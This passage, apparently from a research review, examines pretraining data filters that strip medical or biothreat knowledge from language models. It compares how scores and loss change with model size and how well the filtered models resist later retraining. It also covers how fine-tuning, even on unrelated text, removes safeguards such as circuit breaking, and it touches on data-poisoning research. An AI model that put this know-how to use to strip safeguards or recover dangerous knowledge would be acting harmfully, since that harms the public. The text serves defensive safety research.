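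| Parameters | Document filter, medicine | Document filter, biology | Token filter, medicine | Token filter, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +2.39 | +0.80 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | +2.47 | +0.61 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +2.61 | +0.72 |
| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +3.04 | +1.01 |

The token filter raised medical loss about twice as much as the document filter did, even where it removed less text, but it also raised biology loss about twice as much. At 521 million parameters, medical loss rose 3.4 times as much as biology loss with the document filter and 3.6 times as much with the token filter. The two ratios are similarly close at the other model sizes. Judged by this ratio alone, token filtering has almost no advantage.

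These results are consistent with the sweep because they don't compare the filters at equal medical loss. A document filter strict enough to raise medical loss by 2.61 would have to remove far more than 20% of tokens, and the sweep suggests that its damage to biology would grow faster than its effect on medicine. But a developer can't infer from the sweep that switching to a token filter will reduce the damage to biology, since a token filter that removes the same amount of text may well damage it more.

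### Exam results at 1.8 billion parameters

The models in the sweep were too small to test on exams, so Rathi and Radford also trained models with 1.8 billion parameters, one without a filter and one for each of the three filtering methods. They set each classifier at the threshold with the highest F1. Before testing, they fine-tuned the models on 122,000 general multiple-choice questions to teach them the format, which raised accuracy on similar questions from 23% to 66%.

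The two main medical exams were MedMCQA, drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedQA-USMLE, which has clinical questions in the style of the United States licensing exam. All the filtered models scored near chance on both. This effect looks much stronger than in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where a weapons filter of unknown strictness removed only a third of the margin over chance. On MedQA-USMLE and the medical questions in MMLU, the token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one, as intended. But scores this close to chance are not enough to tell which filter removed more, as was also true of the strictest biothreat filters.

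The paper is slightly inconsistent about general ability. According to the main text, performance did not drop noticeably on any subject the filter was meant to leave intact, but the caption to the results reports a slight drop in biology with token filtering. According to both, the other sciences and the non-scientific subjects in MMLU were unaffected. A small drop in biology would be unsurprising, since it is the closest subject to medicine, and biology loss also rose in Glarou and Jaggi's models. A cloze evaluation gave similar results.

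### Answers to health questions

Rathi and Radford also trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to hold conversations and asked them questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of medical questions that people often search for online. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was correct, relevant and coherent. The token-filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one on all three criteria, but the paper gives two different accounts of how much worse.

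| Drop compared with the unfiltered model | Main text | Figure caption |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 10 times | Up to 20 times |
| Relevance | 4 times | 3 times |
| Coherence | 4 times | 3 times |

The two figures for correctness could both be right if the larger one describes only the worst model, but that would not easily explain why the main text gives the larger drop for relevance and coherence. The practical difference is small. If the judge had accepted 60% of the unfiltered model's answers as correct, a tenfold drop would leave 6% and a twentyfold drop would leave 3%.

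The judge's instructions were lenient. A true answer could count as correct even if it didn't address the question, and an answer could count as coherent if it merely read like normal English. The fall in coherence therefore means that many answers were not fluent. On general instructions without medical content, the same models did about as well as the unfiltered model, so the breakdown was mostly limited to medicine.

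The paper includes answers to five randomly chosen questions. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The document-filtered model also named food but listed the wrong microbes. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the one trained with token removal gave a repetitive answer about cell division. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models discussed low temperatures.

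The document-filtered model kept some medical knowledge. It named chemotherapy, radiation and surgery as treatments for lung cancer, and anticoagulants for a blood clot in an artery. These facts are common and probably appear in many pages that a document filter would classify as non-medical. The token-filtered models recommended regular "lung cleaning" in one case and described the clot as an infection in another. Five questions are too few for a reliable measurement, but these answers fit the judge's finding that document filtering had a milder effect.

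### What loss can and cannot show

Loss on medical papers exaggerates the effect of token filtering. At each position included in the loss, training raises the probability of the actual next token and lowers the probability of every other token. If the filter flags a word such as "catheter" wherever it occurs, that word is never the target during training. The model therefore learns to assign it a very low probability, which raises the loss on medical text even if the model has learned some of the word's meaning.

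Rathi and Radford use exams partly because they recognise that this gives loss masking an unfair advantage. The model answers the multiple-choice exams with a letter, so assigning low probability to medical words should not affect its score. The near-chance scores therefore support the view that the models lack medical knowledge. Low probabilities on medical words probably inflate the compute slowdowns that Rathi and Radford report, which are based on loss. They also affect Glarou and Jaggi's table, because the correct answers to medical questions consist largely of medical words.

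The choice of test text can reverse the result. At 113 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi's document filter raised the loss on medical exam answers 2.8 times as much as the loss on biology answers. But on scientific text, it did more harm to biology, the subject it was supposed to spare, raising the loss 1.29 times as much on biology abstracts from bioRxiv as on medical papers from PubMed. This may be because much of a medical paper is statistics and general scientific prose, which a model can learn to predict from other sources.

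A rise in loss also doesn't guarantee that a model has lost a particular ability. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. This raised the loss on viral proteins even in small models. But the models' ability to rank mutations by their effect on a protein, which could help somebody alter a virus, fell significantly only in the two largest of the five model sizes.

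Even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the drop was uneven. The correlation between predicted and measured rankings fell by an average of 0.124 over 31 sets of laboratory measurements on viral proteins. It fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the influenza family. A developer who looked only at the average drop would not know that the filter had barely affected predictions for influenza.

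### Medicine compared with biothreat knowledge

Medicine is in several ways an easy subject to filter. Medical text is plentiful, so a classifier has many examples to learn from, and the autoencoder had hundreds of medical features. Rathi and Radford warn that autoencoders built for small models may lack suitable features for more difficult subjects. The models that supplied the labels were also far more capable than the models trained in the study. A company filtering data for its most advanced model has no stronger model to supply the labels.

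Medical vocabulary is also distinctive, so a sentence about inserting a catheter is clearly medical. A sentence about growing a virus in cell culture is more ambiguous, because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme might use identical words. Filtering by token does not resolve that ambiguity. Rathi and Radford accept that pretraining filters are hard to get right for dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, but they still consider filtering the safer choice while other safeguards remain weak.

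Medical knowledge is also harder to remove than biothreat knowledge because it appears all over the web, including in news reports, recipes and biographies, so a filter has to catch it in many settings. Biothreat knowledge is probably concentrated in fewer documents, where a document filter may find most of it. This could partly explain why models in *Deep Ignorance* scored close to chance on the cloze questions after filters removed a few percent of documents, without token filtering.

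Both comparisons assume that a classifier can recognise the text that gives a model an ability. Rathi and Radford trained theirs to recognise text about medicine, which isn't quite the same. Some medical text may contribute little to the exam scores, and some text that improves medical reasoning may not mention medicine. Similarly, a page on fermentation or drying powders might teach a skill useful for making weapons without containing any words that a biothreat classifier would flag.

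The data for the protein models had an unusually clear boundary between what to remove and what to keep. A public database records which organism each protein comes from, so Maiwald and colleagues could use it to select viral proteins, and loss on non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.008. No database sorts sentences by how useful they are to a weapons programme. A medical sweep could come closer to the problem of filtering such text if it targeted only a narrow part of virology and immunology, such as laboratory methods for growing viruses, and treated the rest as general ability to preserve.

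## How model size and labelling errors change the results

Comparing medical filters at 521 million parameters gives little idea of how well they would work on a much larger model. A larger model learns more from the same text, so it might learn more medicine from whatever a filter misses. Rathi and Radford trained models of several sizes between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, with and without filters, and measured how the compute slowdown changed with model size.

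### Compute slowdown at different sizes

The slowdown depends on C_u, the compute with which an unfiltered model would match a filtered model's loss on medical papers. Rathi and Radford estimate it by joining neighbouring unfiltered models with straight lines on a plot of loss against compute, with both axes logarithmic. Suppose one unfiltered model has a loss of 3.2 with 1 unit of compute and the next has a loss of 2.8 with 16 units. If a filtered model trained with 100 units has a loss of 3.0, then

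C_u = 16^((ln 3.2 − ln 3.0) / (ln 3.2 − ln 2.8)) ≈ 3.8,

and the slowdown is 100 / 3.8, or about 26.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. Both had grown with model size.

These figures can be converted into model sizes. Training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew with the square of that number. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the document-filtered model predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model with 1.8 billion / √30, or roughly 330 million, parameters. For token removal, the equivalent is about 22 million parameters.

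That is smaller than any model in the main series, which starts at 61 million parameters. Interpolating within that series could give a slowdown of at most about 890. Rathi and Radford also list settings for a 13-million-parameter model, which would cover the gap if they included it among the unfiltered models. If they did not, the figure of 7,000 depends on extending the line beyond the data and is much less certain than the figure of 30.

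The evidence for this trend also comes only from loss, which exaggerates the effect of token filtering. Longer training may further lower the probabilities that a model gives to filtered words, which would make the slowdown grow with scale even if the model's lack of medical knowledge did not. This problem is much smaller for document filtering, and its slowdown also grew with scale, so at least part of the trend is probably real.

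The slowdown grows because loss on medical papers falls more slowly with compute in the filtered models. If the unfiltered loss is proportional to C^(−α) and the filtered loss to C^(−β), with β smaller than α, then

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − β/α).

For example, if β were half of α, a hundredfold increase in compute would raise both the slowdown and C_u tenfold, so the larger filtered model would know more medicine than the smaller one. A growing slowdown shows that the filtered model is falling further behind an unfiltered model of the same size, but not that its knowledge stays below any fixed level, which is what matters if the knowledge is dangerous.

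Glarou and Jaggi's experiments on a second set of models support this trend only weakly. The increase in medical loss from document filtering showed no clear trend with model size. With token filtering, the increase grew slightly over the three smaller sizes, where the filter removed the same share of text. Even a constant increase in loss can mean a growing slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute as models improve, but Glarou and Jaggi do not report slowdowns.

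A filter's effectiveness also depends on when in training it starts. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters and started filtering partway through. Starting after 40% of training made the filter about ten times less effective, measured by the slowdown.

### Errors in the labels

A late start exposes the model to all the medical text for a while, whereas labelling errors expose it to a little medical text throughout. To measure the effect of such errors, Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best token classifier and flipped each one with probability r, from medical to non-medical or the reverse. The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping a wrong label corrects it, so the total error rate is

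0.11 × (1 − r) + 0.89 × r = 0.11 + 0.78r.

A flip rate of 5% raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. The models trained at each error rate had up to 521 million parameters. The first small increases in error weakened the filter sharply, while further increases at high error rates made little difference. These results appear only in a plot, so the exact losses are hard to state.

Repetition in the corpus would explain the sharp initial drop. Suppose a medical fact appears in 40 places and the original classifier catches them all. With a flip rate of 5%, two of the 40 get through on average, and the chance that none does is 0.95^40, or about 13%. At a flip rate of 10%, that chance falls to 1.5%. A low flip rate is therefore enough for most facts to appear in the training data at least once.

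Random flips, though, differ from the errors a real classifier makes. A real classifier errs mostly on borderline text and rarely misses plainly medical text, such as a description of chemotherapy. Its mistakes also cluster by topic. If it doesn't recognise veterinary papers, for instance, it leaves that whole branch of medicine in the corpus while catching nearly everything else. Two classifiers with the same error rate could therefore leave very different knowledge in a model, and average loss on medical papers might not show the difference.

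Comparing real classifiers avoids this problem. Rathi and Radford filtered with six medical token classifiers, all at the same strictness, whose F1 scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The classifiers with higher scores generally made better filters. Among Anthropic's weapons filters, however, adding the classifier with the best F1 gave the worst result. F1 was probably a better guide for the medical classifiers because their test pages came from the same web collection as the pretraining text, whereas a language model wrote Anthropic's test set.

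A developer may not have accurate token labels. Rathi and Radford tried giving every token the label of the sentence or document it came from. Classifiers trained on these coarse labels made only slightly worse filters, although the disadvantage grew with model size.

In another test, a weak classifier labelled the training data for a stronger one. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one when both classified tokens, but did worse when both classified documents. This may be because a corpus contains far more tokens than documents, so random errors in token labels are more likely to average out.

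### Strict filters on larger models

A classifier that misses too much can be made stricter by lowering its threshold. Rathi and Radford tested this with filters that mask the loss on flagged tokens, training models of up to 521 million parameters at each level of strictness. As model size increased, the models trained with stricter filters came closer to the best trade-off between high loss on medicine and low loss on everything else. But stricter filters also raised the loss on general text, by a large amount when they removed many tokens.

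The proposed explanation is that a strict filter removes nearly all of the target text but only part of the general text, and a large enough model can still learn the general subjects from what remains. For example, if a medical fact and a biology fact each appear 500 times, a strict filter might leave 2 mentions of the medical fact and 200 of the biology fact. A large enough model could still learn the biology fact from those 200 mentions.

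| Invented example | Mentions needed to learn a fact | Learns the biology fact | Learns the medical fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 300 | No | No |
| Larger model | 50 | Yes | No |
| Very large model | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The strict filter removes too much for the small model, which would have learned both facts from the complete corpus. It works well for the larger model. It fails for the very large model, which learns efficiently enough to pick up medicine from two mentions but also to relearn biology. The argument for strict filters therefore holds only over a range of model sizes, and no one has yet found the upper end of that range experimentally.

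Rathi and Radford conclude that even a poor classifier can make a good filter if the threshold is low enough and the model is large enough. However, they tested this with their best classifier. A poor classifier may give some medical text such low scores that the filter would have to remove most of the corpus to catch it. The label-noise experiment doesn't rule this out, because they flipped the labels after applying the threshold.

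### When no quality filter beats the unfiltered web

Other experiments suggest that removing text does more harm at larger scales. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto) tested five common quality filters on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Stop words: requires at least two very common English words | 50.4% |
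| Repetition: removes pages with many duplicate passages | 45.3% |
| English: removes pages unlikely to be in English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb: combines these three with similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline: adds duplicate removal and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

Models of several sizes were trained on each version of the text for up to 100 billion tokens, which required repeating the text many times. Performance was measured as the average loss on three collections of general and educational text. A 15-million-parameter model always did better with any of the four milder filters than with no filter. For models with 330 million parameters or more, training on the unfiltered text eventually gave better results than using any of the five filters, and larger models reached that point after less training.

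DCLM-Baseline left only about 14 million tokens, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The unfiltered sample still performed better when Mohri and colleagues gave DCLM-Baseline 100 million tokens of equally selected text.

The training needed for unfiltered data to beat RefinedWeb grew quickly with the size of the sample. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over 670 million unfiltered tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion. Extrapolating to a collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training without a filter would become the best option at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they give for the largest current pretraining runs. If the extrapolation holds that far, ordinary quality filters should remain useful for some time.

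These results are consistent with those on medical filters, because the two experiments measure different things. Mohri and colleagues tested which text gives the lowest general loss when compute is no constraint, not whether a filter kept a model from learning a particular subject. The results agree on the one question both experiments address, since a strict medical filter also raised general loss.

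The Stanford and medical experiments differ in how scarce text was. The Stanford models trained repeatedly on a small sample, so they had no other text to replace the useful text a filter removed. The 1.8-billion-parameter medical models needed only about 36 billion tokens by the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, and a large web collection can easily supply that many even after filtering. A developer who already trains on nearly all the available text would probably lose more general ability to a strict filter than the medical experiments suggest.

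### Confining a subject to removable parameters

To explain why large models tolerate poor text, Mohri and colleagues suggest that they can process it in components that don't interfere with the rest. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, create such a separation deliberately. Their method trains on the target text but confines what the model learns from it to a small set of parameters, which they delete afterwards. It is intended for cases where the labels are poor, and works as follows:

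1. They reserve part of every layer for the target subject, in their main experiment one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units.
2. When a document has the target label, training changes only the reserved parameters.
3. When a document is confidently labelled as harmless, they switch the reserved parameters off, so that the model learns to work without them.
4. All other documents train the whole model in the normal way.
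5. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target subject. Wikipedia's topic classifier supplied the labels, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared the method with a weak filter that removed only the biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They trained all the models for the same number of steps and averaged the results over three runs.

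The table gives the share of training compute that an unfiltered model could save and still match each model's loss. A negative figure means the unfiltered model would need more compute.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Removable parameters | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The biology figures correspond to compute slowdowns of about 20, 25 and 100 times. The last is very rough, because a penalty that rounds to 99% could mean a slowdown anywhere from 67 to 200 times. These figures should be less inflated than those for medical token filtering, because Shilov and colleagues adjusted each model's word probabilities before measuring loss, so that words given low probability would not dominate the result. The filtered models improved on general topics because those topics made up more of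 their fixed amount of training.

The strict filter removed hardly any more biology knowledge than the weak one, but it damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects far more. This is a poor test of a low threshold, because the strict filter removed those subjects wholesale and left the model little to relearn them from. A classifier with a low threshold would have removed the articles closest to biology first.

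Removable parameters suppressed biology most. They preserved neighbouring subjects better than the strict filter did, but did worse than the weak filter on both neighbouring and general subjects. Shilov and colleagues still describe the trade-off as better than with either filter, because their model had a higher biology loss than the filtered models had when those models reached the same loss on other subjects during training. A developer satisfied with a slowdown of 20 could reasonably prefer the weak filter.

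The case for removable parameters is stronger when many documents have the wrong label. In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. With a filter, loss on Spanish dropped quickly once even a small share of it got through. With removable parameters, the final model learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as it would have from 965,000 (0.7% as many) in ordinary training.

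They also simulated classifiers with a wide range of error rates. A filter suppressed Spanish as well as the removable parameters did only when its classifier missed no Spanish. Across most of the range, though, the filter preserved English better, so the removable parameters' stronger suppression of Spanish again came with weaker English.

The reserved parameters can absorb knowledge even from unlabelled Spanish text because they soon specialise in Spanish. When the model then trains on an unlabelled Spanish story, those parameters contribute most to its predictions and receive the largest updates. In models from 8 million to 64 million parameters, a smaller share of the knowledge leaked into the other parameters as model size increased. If that trend continued, larger models would tolerate labelling errors better. But Spanish is much easier to tell from English than dangerous virology is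 from ordinary virology, and even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

### Learning from the documents a filter misses

If a filter misses a document, the whole model trains on it. Shilov and colleagues worry that very large models could learn a dangerous subject from only a few such documents. They cite research by Souly and colleagues on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in a training corpus. In that research, the number of planted documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as the models and their corpora grew.

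If the same were true of missed documents, filters would need higher recall as corpora grew. For example, if 200 documents were enough to teach a subject, a filter would need recall above 98% in a corpus with 10,000 documents on that subject, and above 99.98% in a corpus with a million. The comparison with poisoning is loose, though. Attackers design planted documents to teach one simple behaviour, whereas producing a pathogen takes many separate pieces of knowledge, and the missed documents might not contain them all.

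A simple mathematical model in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* helps show what the danger depends on. It treats a large, thoroughly trained language model as taking a weighted vote of its training examples, in which those most similar to the question count most:

P(answer) = weight of the examples with that answer / weight of all examples.

Mohri and colleagues use this to work out when a quality filter helps, but it can also describe what happens when a filter misses documents. Suppose the documents on a dangerous question have a total weight of 1,000, of which 900 supports the right answer, and the unrelated text has a total weight of 10 and supports other answers. The table shows the probability of the right answer after a filter removes the relevant documents evenly.

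| Relevant documents removed | Unrelated text has weight 10 | Unrelated text has weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 90% |
| 99% | 45% | 89% |
| 99.9% | 8% | 82% |

The right-hand column represents a model that is better at ignoring irrelevant text, for which even the 0.1% of documents that remain are enough. Language models don't literally work like this, so the figures can't be used to estimate how many documents a real model would need. They illustrate how a filter that works on one model could fail on another that is better at ignoring irrelevant text, without letting through any more text.

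Some experimental evidence also suggests that larger models learn more from poor fragments. Mohri and colleagues added web pages to their sample after randomly shuffling the words within each page. This hurt a 15-million-parameter model but eventually helped one with 330 million parameters, unless the shuffled text was eight times the size of the original sample. Shuffling destroys the sentences but preserves which words occur together, and the larger model could apparently use that information. A filter might leave similar traces of the target subject.

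Measured by slowdown, medical filters have so far become more effective as models grow, up to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford accept that this trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn from a few samples the filter missed or from documents found with a search tool. They argue that filtering would still be useful then, because a model that has to work out a subject step by step gives monitoring classifiers more text to examine.

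Their largest model took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a millionth of the compute in the largest current runs. The Deep Ignorance models used more compute, but all had the same number of parameters, so they can't show a trend with size. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a survey, still lists scaling data filters to larger models and datasets as an unsolved problem. It also lists as open whether models can learn dangerous abilities from harmless text, and how much text this would take. Based on the evidence so far, it suggests that filtering out whole fields of science gives more durable protection than filtering out niche topics.

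O'Brien has said he especially wants to study how pretraining filters scale. EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, a lab O'Brien is building for compute-intensive safety research, hoped to run such a study in 2026 if they could get enough compute. It does not appear to have been published as of early October.

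## Resistance of filtered models to retraining on the removed subject

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so filtering protects such a model only while the missing knowledge is hard to restore. The alternative is to train on the full corpus and suppress the unwanted knowledge afterwards. Either approach can lower test scores to near chance, as the strictest biothreat filters and circuit breaking, a suppression method, both did. The case for filtering therefore depends on how much more retraining a filtered model needs than a suppressed one before its scores recover.

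### Why suppressed knowledge returns quickly

Suppressing knowledge after pretraining seems to leave most of it in the model's parameters and change only how the model uses it. O'Brien and colleagues cite research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of existing abilities. Retraining only has to undo the wrapper to restore those abilities. Because the wrapper hid many facts at once, undoing it can bring back all of them, even those that the retraining text doesn't mention.

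Suppose a subject consists of 1,000 facts and the retraining text covers 100 of them. A model that learned the subject in pretraining and was later trained to suppress it might recover nearly all 1,000. A perfectly filtered model never learned the facts, so it could learn only the 100 and whatever it can infer from them, and it would have to read each fact often enough to remember it.

Real filters are imperfect, so a filtered model falls somewhere between these two cases. It has learned something about the removed subject from content the filter missed, and it has learned ordinary biology that helps it learn from virology papers. A stricter filter should slow retraining because it usually leaves less of both kinds of material in the training data.

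If this account is right, training on unrelated text could revive suppressed knowledge by disturbing the wrapper, but it could not supply knowledge the model never had.

### Biothreat knowledge after 10,000 steps

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their two main filtered models, the blocklist/blocklist model and the hybrid blocklist/0.0105 model, on papers about the target subjects for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. They report that both models still resisted the retraining at the end. They gave the same retraining to unfiltered models treated with circuit breaking, with and without added adversarial training. These safeguards failed so much sooner that the team puts the advantage of filtering at more than a factor of ten.

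Few earlier safeguards had been tested with anywhere near this much retraining. Of ten earlier tests the paper lists, seven stopped at or before 1,000 steps, and the longest ran for 3,000. Most earlier safeguards failed within a few hundred steps.

The result is only a lower bound because the amount of retraining was fixed. O'Brien and colleagues also don't define resistance by a fixed score. They report scores during retraining only as plotted curves, so the remaining gap to the unfiltered model is hard to state exactly.

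O'Brien and colleagues trained the same models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biothreats. As the wrapper account predicts, the filtered models' target knowledge did not change, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove a post-training safeguard accidentally, and an attacker could remove one without finding any relevant papers.

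This resistance is also the best evidence that the filtered models lack the knowledge. Low test scores alone aren't enough, because a model that knows the answers but has learned not to give them would also score low. O'Brien and colleagues point out that resistance to many kinds of tampering would help a developer argue that a model is incapable of a dangerous task, even if the developer never releases its parameters.

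The paper draws no conclusion about which filter resisted retraining longer, and it gives no separate figures for the two that would show this. Even with separate figures, the comparison would be a weak test of strictness, because both models had the same pretraining filter and differed only in annealing. It is also somewhat unclear which models the team tested. The main text describes the more lenient model as the hybrid, but the list of released models marks the 0.0105/0.0105 model as the one tested.

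The much milder 0.5/0.5 model would have been more informative, since it should relearn the subject faster if strictness matters. The list doesn't mark it as tested. The model is public, so other researchers could test it without pretraining anything. The original retraining took about 17 hours on two GPUs.

### Medical models and the effect of size

Rathi and Radford retrained the models that had medical text filtered out of their pretraining data until their loss on medical papers matched the unfiltered model's. They compared these models with one that had undergone RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activations on medical text towards a random direction while trying to leave its activations on other text unchanged.

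At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as the unlearned model, the model with loss masking 3 times as many, and the model with token removal 13 times as many. Document filtering therefore had only a modest advantage over unlearning. The difference between filters was larger, with token removal requiring almost nine times as many tokens as document filtering.

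In the example that Rathi and Radford plot, the unlearned model's loss on medical papers before retraining was 10.73, three times that of the model with token removal. Nearly all of this difference disappeared within a few steps of retraining, so a developer who chose a safeguard by its initial loss would have picked the one that failed first.

The slow recovery of the token-filtered models also makes it less likely that their high loss merely reflects low probabilities on medical words. A few steps of retraining should have corrected that, as they did for the unlearned model, but the filtered models' loss fell gradually. Word probabilities may still account for some of the 13-fold advantage, but probably not most of it.

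Whichever safeguard they had, larger models needed less retraining to recover, as a share of their pretraining. This share fell fastest for the unlearned models, so the advantage of filtering grew with model size. The compute slowdown from filtering also grows with size, so a large filtered model starts retraining further behind its unfiltered counterpart than a small one does. It can still catch up after a smaller share of extra training because it learns more from each new token.

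Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model with 113 million parameters needed 0.13 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model, and their model with 1,030 million parameters needed 0.10 million. Pretraining grew ninefold between these two sizes, from roughly 2.3 billion to 21 billion tokens. Resistance, measured as a share of pretraining tokens, therefore fell by a factor of about 12, from 0.006% to 0.0005%.

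### What it means to match the unfiltered model

A recovery after 0.10 million tokens seems hard to reconcile with biothreat models that resisted retraining for 305 million. The papers in the biothreat retraining set average about 6,200 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is equivalent to 16 papers, too few for any model to learn medicine.

The results probably differ because the medical experiments measure loss on medical papers, which is easier to restore than the question-answering ability that O'Brien and colleagues tested. The unfiltered model learned from educational web pages and was not retrained on medical papers before the comparison, so the filtered model can match its loss partly by learning the style of medical papers. Learning that style does little to improve answers to questions. Document filtering had also raised the loss on medical papers fairly little, so retraining had little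 to reverse.

The token counts are therefore useful for comparing safeguards within one experiment, but they are a poor estimate of how long retraining would take to restore medical knowledge. A better test would be to retrain both the filtered and unfiltered models on the same papers and measure when the filtered model catches up on exam questions.

### Training against the removed text

O'Brien and colleagues tried to go further than filtering by training their model on false information about biothreats, on the theory that this would slow the model's later learning of correct information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers on the target subjects in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other was a radical distortion full of school-level cell biology. They mixed both versions into the annealing data.

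The false texts slowed relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions. On other tests, they raised the model's knowledge of the removed subject more often than they lowered it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the texts made the model familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to exploit hints in the questions. The team also rewrote each paper separately, so the errors probably did not form a consistent set of false beliefs.

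Glarou and Jaggi had more success with a simpler use of the removed text. Their method, DETER, builds on their document filter. It takes the most medical quarter of the removed text and regularly trains the model to predict it worse. Leaving aside the details of the optimiser, which computes each update, the two kinds of training step are

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × (gradient of the loss on kept text)

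suppression step: θ ← θ + c × η × (gradient of the loss on removed text)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, η is the learning rate, and c sets the strength of suppression. The plus sign makes the loss on medical text go up instead of down. In the main experiments, one suppression step followed every 50 ordinary steps, from the start of pretraining to the end.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model of the same size. The unlearned models were also document-filtered, so their column shows what unlearning adds to filtering. That column can't be compared with Rathi and Radford's ratios.

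| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter and unlearning | DETER | DETER relative to document filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 times |

DETER is the only method here whose resistance grew by a large factor with model size. Harsher settings probably don't explain the growth, since Glarou and Jaggi used a lower suppression strength for the largest model (3 instead of 5). Adding unlearning to the document filter raised its resistance by only 30% to 50% at every size.

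DETER slightly reduced general ability. At 1,030 million parameters, it raised the loss on held-out general web text by 0.01 compared with no filter, while the document filter alone lowered it by 0.02. Loss on correct answers to general exam questions rose by 0.16 with DETER and 0.03 with the filter alone. For biology, the subject closest to medicine, it rose by 0.59 and 0.44. The effect on biology was larger in the smallest DETER model, where loss rose by 1.01, against 0.49 for the filter alone. Suppression also requires about 2% more steps, and Glarou and Jaggi did not count this extra compute against the method.

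Stronger suppression increased resistance only up to a point. Beyond that, general loss kept rising, but relearning became hardly any slower. Starting suppression later increased resistance in most cases but raised biology loss more. At 521 million parameters, suppression that began after 60% of pretraining made the model 16 times as resistant as filtering alone did, compared with 13.5 times for suppression from the start, but it raised biology loss by 1.02 instead of 0.70. Suppression also worked without a filter in the smallest model, but combining the two gave a much better balance between resistance and general loss.

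One of Glarou and Jaggi's experiments again indicates that making a model much worse at a subject doesn't make the subject proportionally harder to relearn. An optimiser keeps running statistics of past gradients, and they normally kept separate statistics for the two kinds of step. When they shared the statistics in a 224-million-parameter model, medical loss before retraining rose by 25.2 instead of 8.1, but the model relearned medicine sooner, with 2.5 times the resistance of the filter alone instead of 3.4 times. Its biology loss rose by 54 instead of 2.

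DETER's advantage over token filtering is less secure than it appears in the table. At 1,030 million parameters, DETER resisted retraining nine times as long as token filtering when measured on medical papers. Glarou and Jaggi also measured loss on correct answers to medical exam questions, the measure closest to medical knowledge. They continued retraining their two largest models until the retraining data equalled 0.08% of the pretraining tokens, about 16 million tokens for the largest. The DETER models had higher loss than the document-filtered models throughout, but by the end they were level with the token-filtered ones. Token filtering and suppression could be combined, but nobody has yet reported trying it.

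DETER's resistance rises smoothly over four sizes, so the trend is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact multiples could easily change with another pretraining seed.

### Whether the extra cost would stop an attacker

Retraining eventually overcame every safeguard that Glarou and Jaggi tested. Even DETER required only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the pretraining tokens. The 305 million tokens in the biothreat experiment were less than 0.06% of the number used to pretrain those models. Computing power is therefore not much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues concede that somebody able to run 100 steps of retraining could almost certainly run thousands.

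O'Brien and colleagues argue that the hard part of retraining is finding good text to train on. Their retraining used papers that WMDP's creators had collected. Creating WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and they estimate that a comparable collection could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy. An attacker without expertise may not recognise which papers matter, and some of the necessary knowledge may never have been published.

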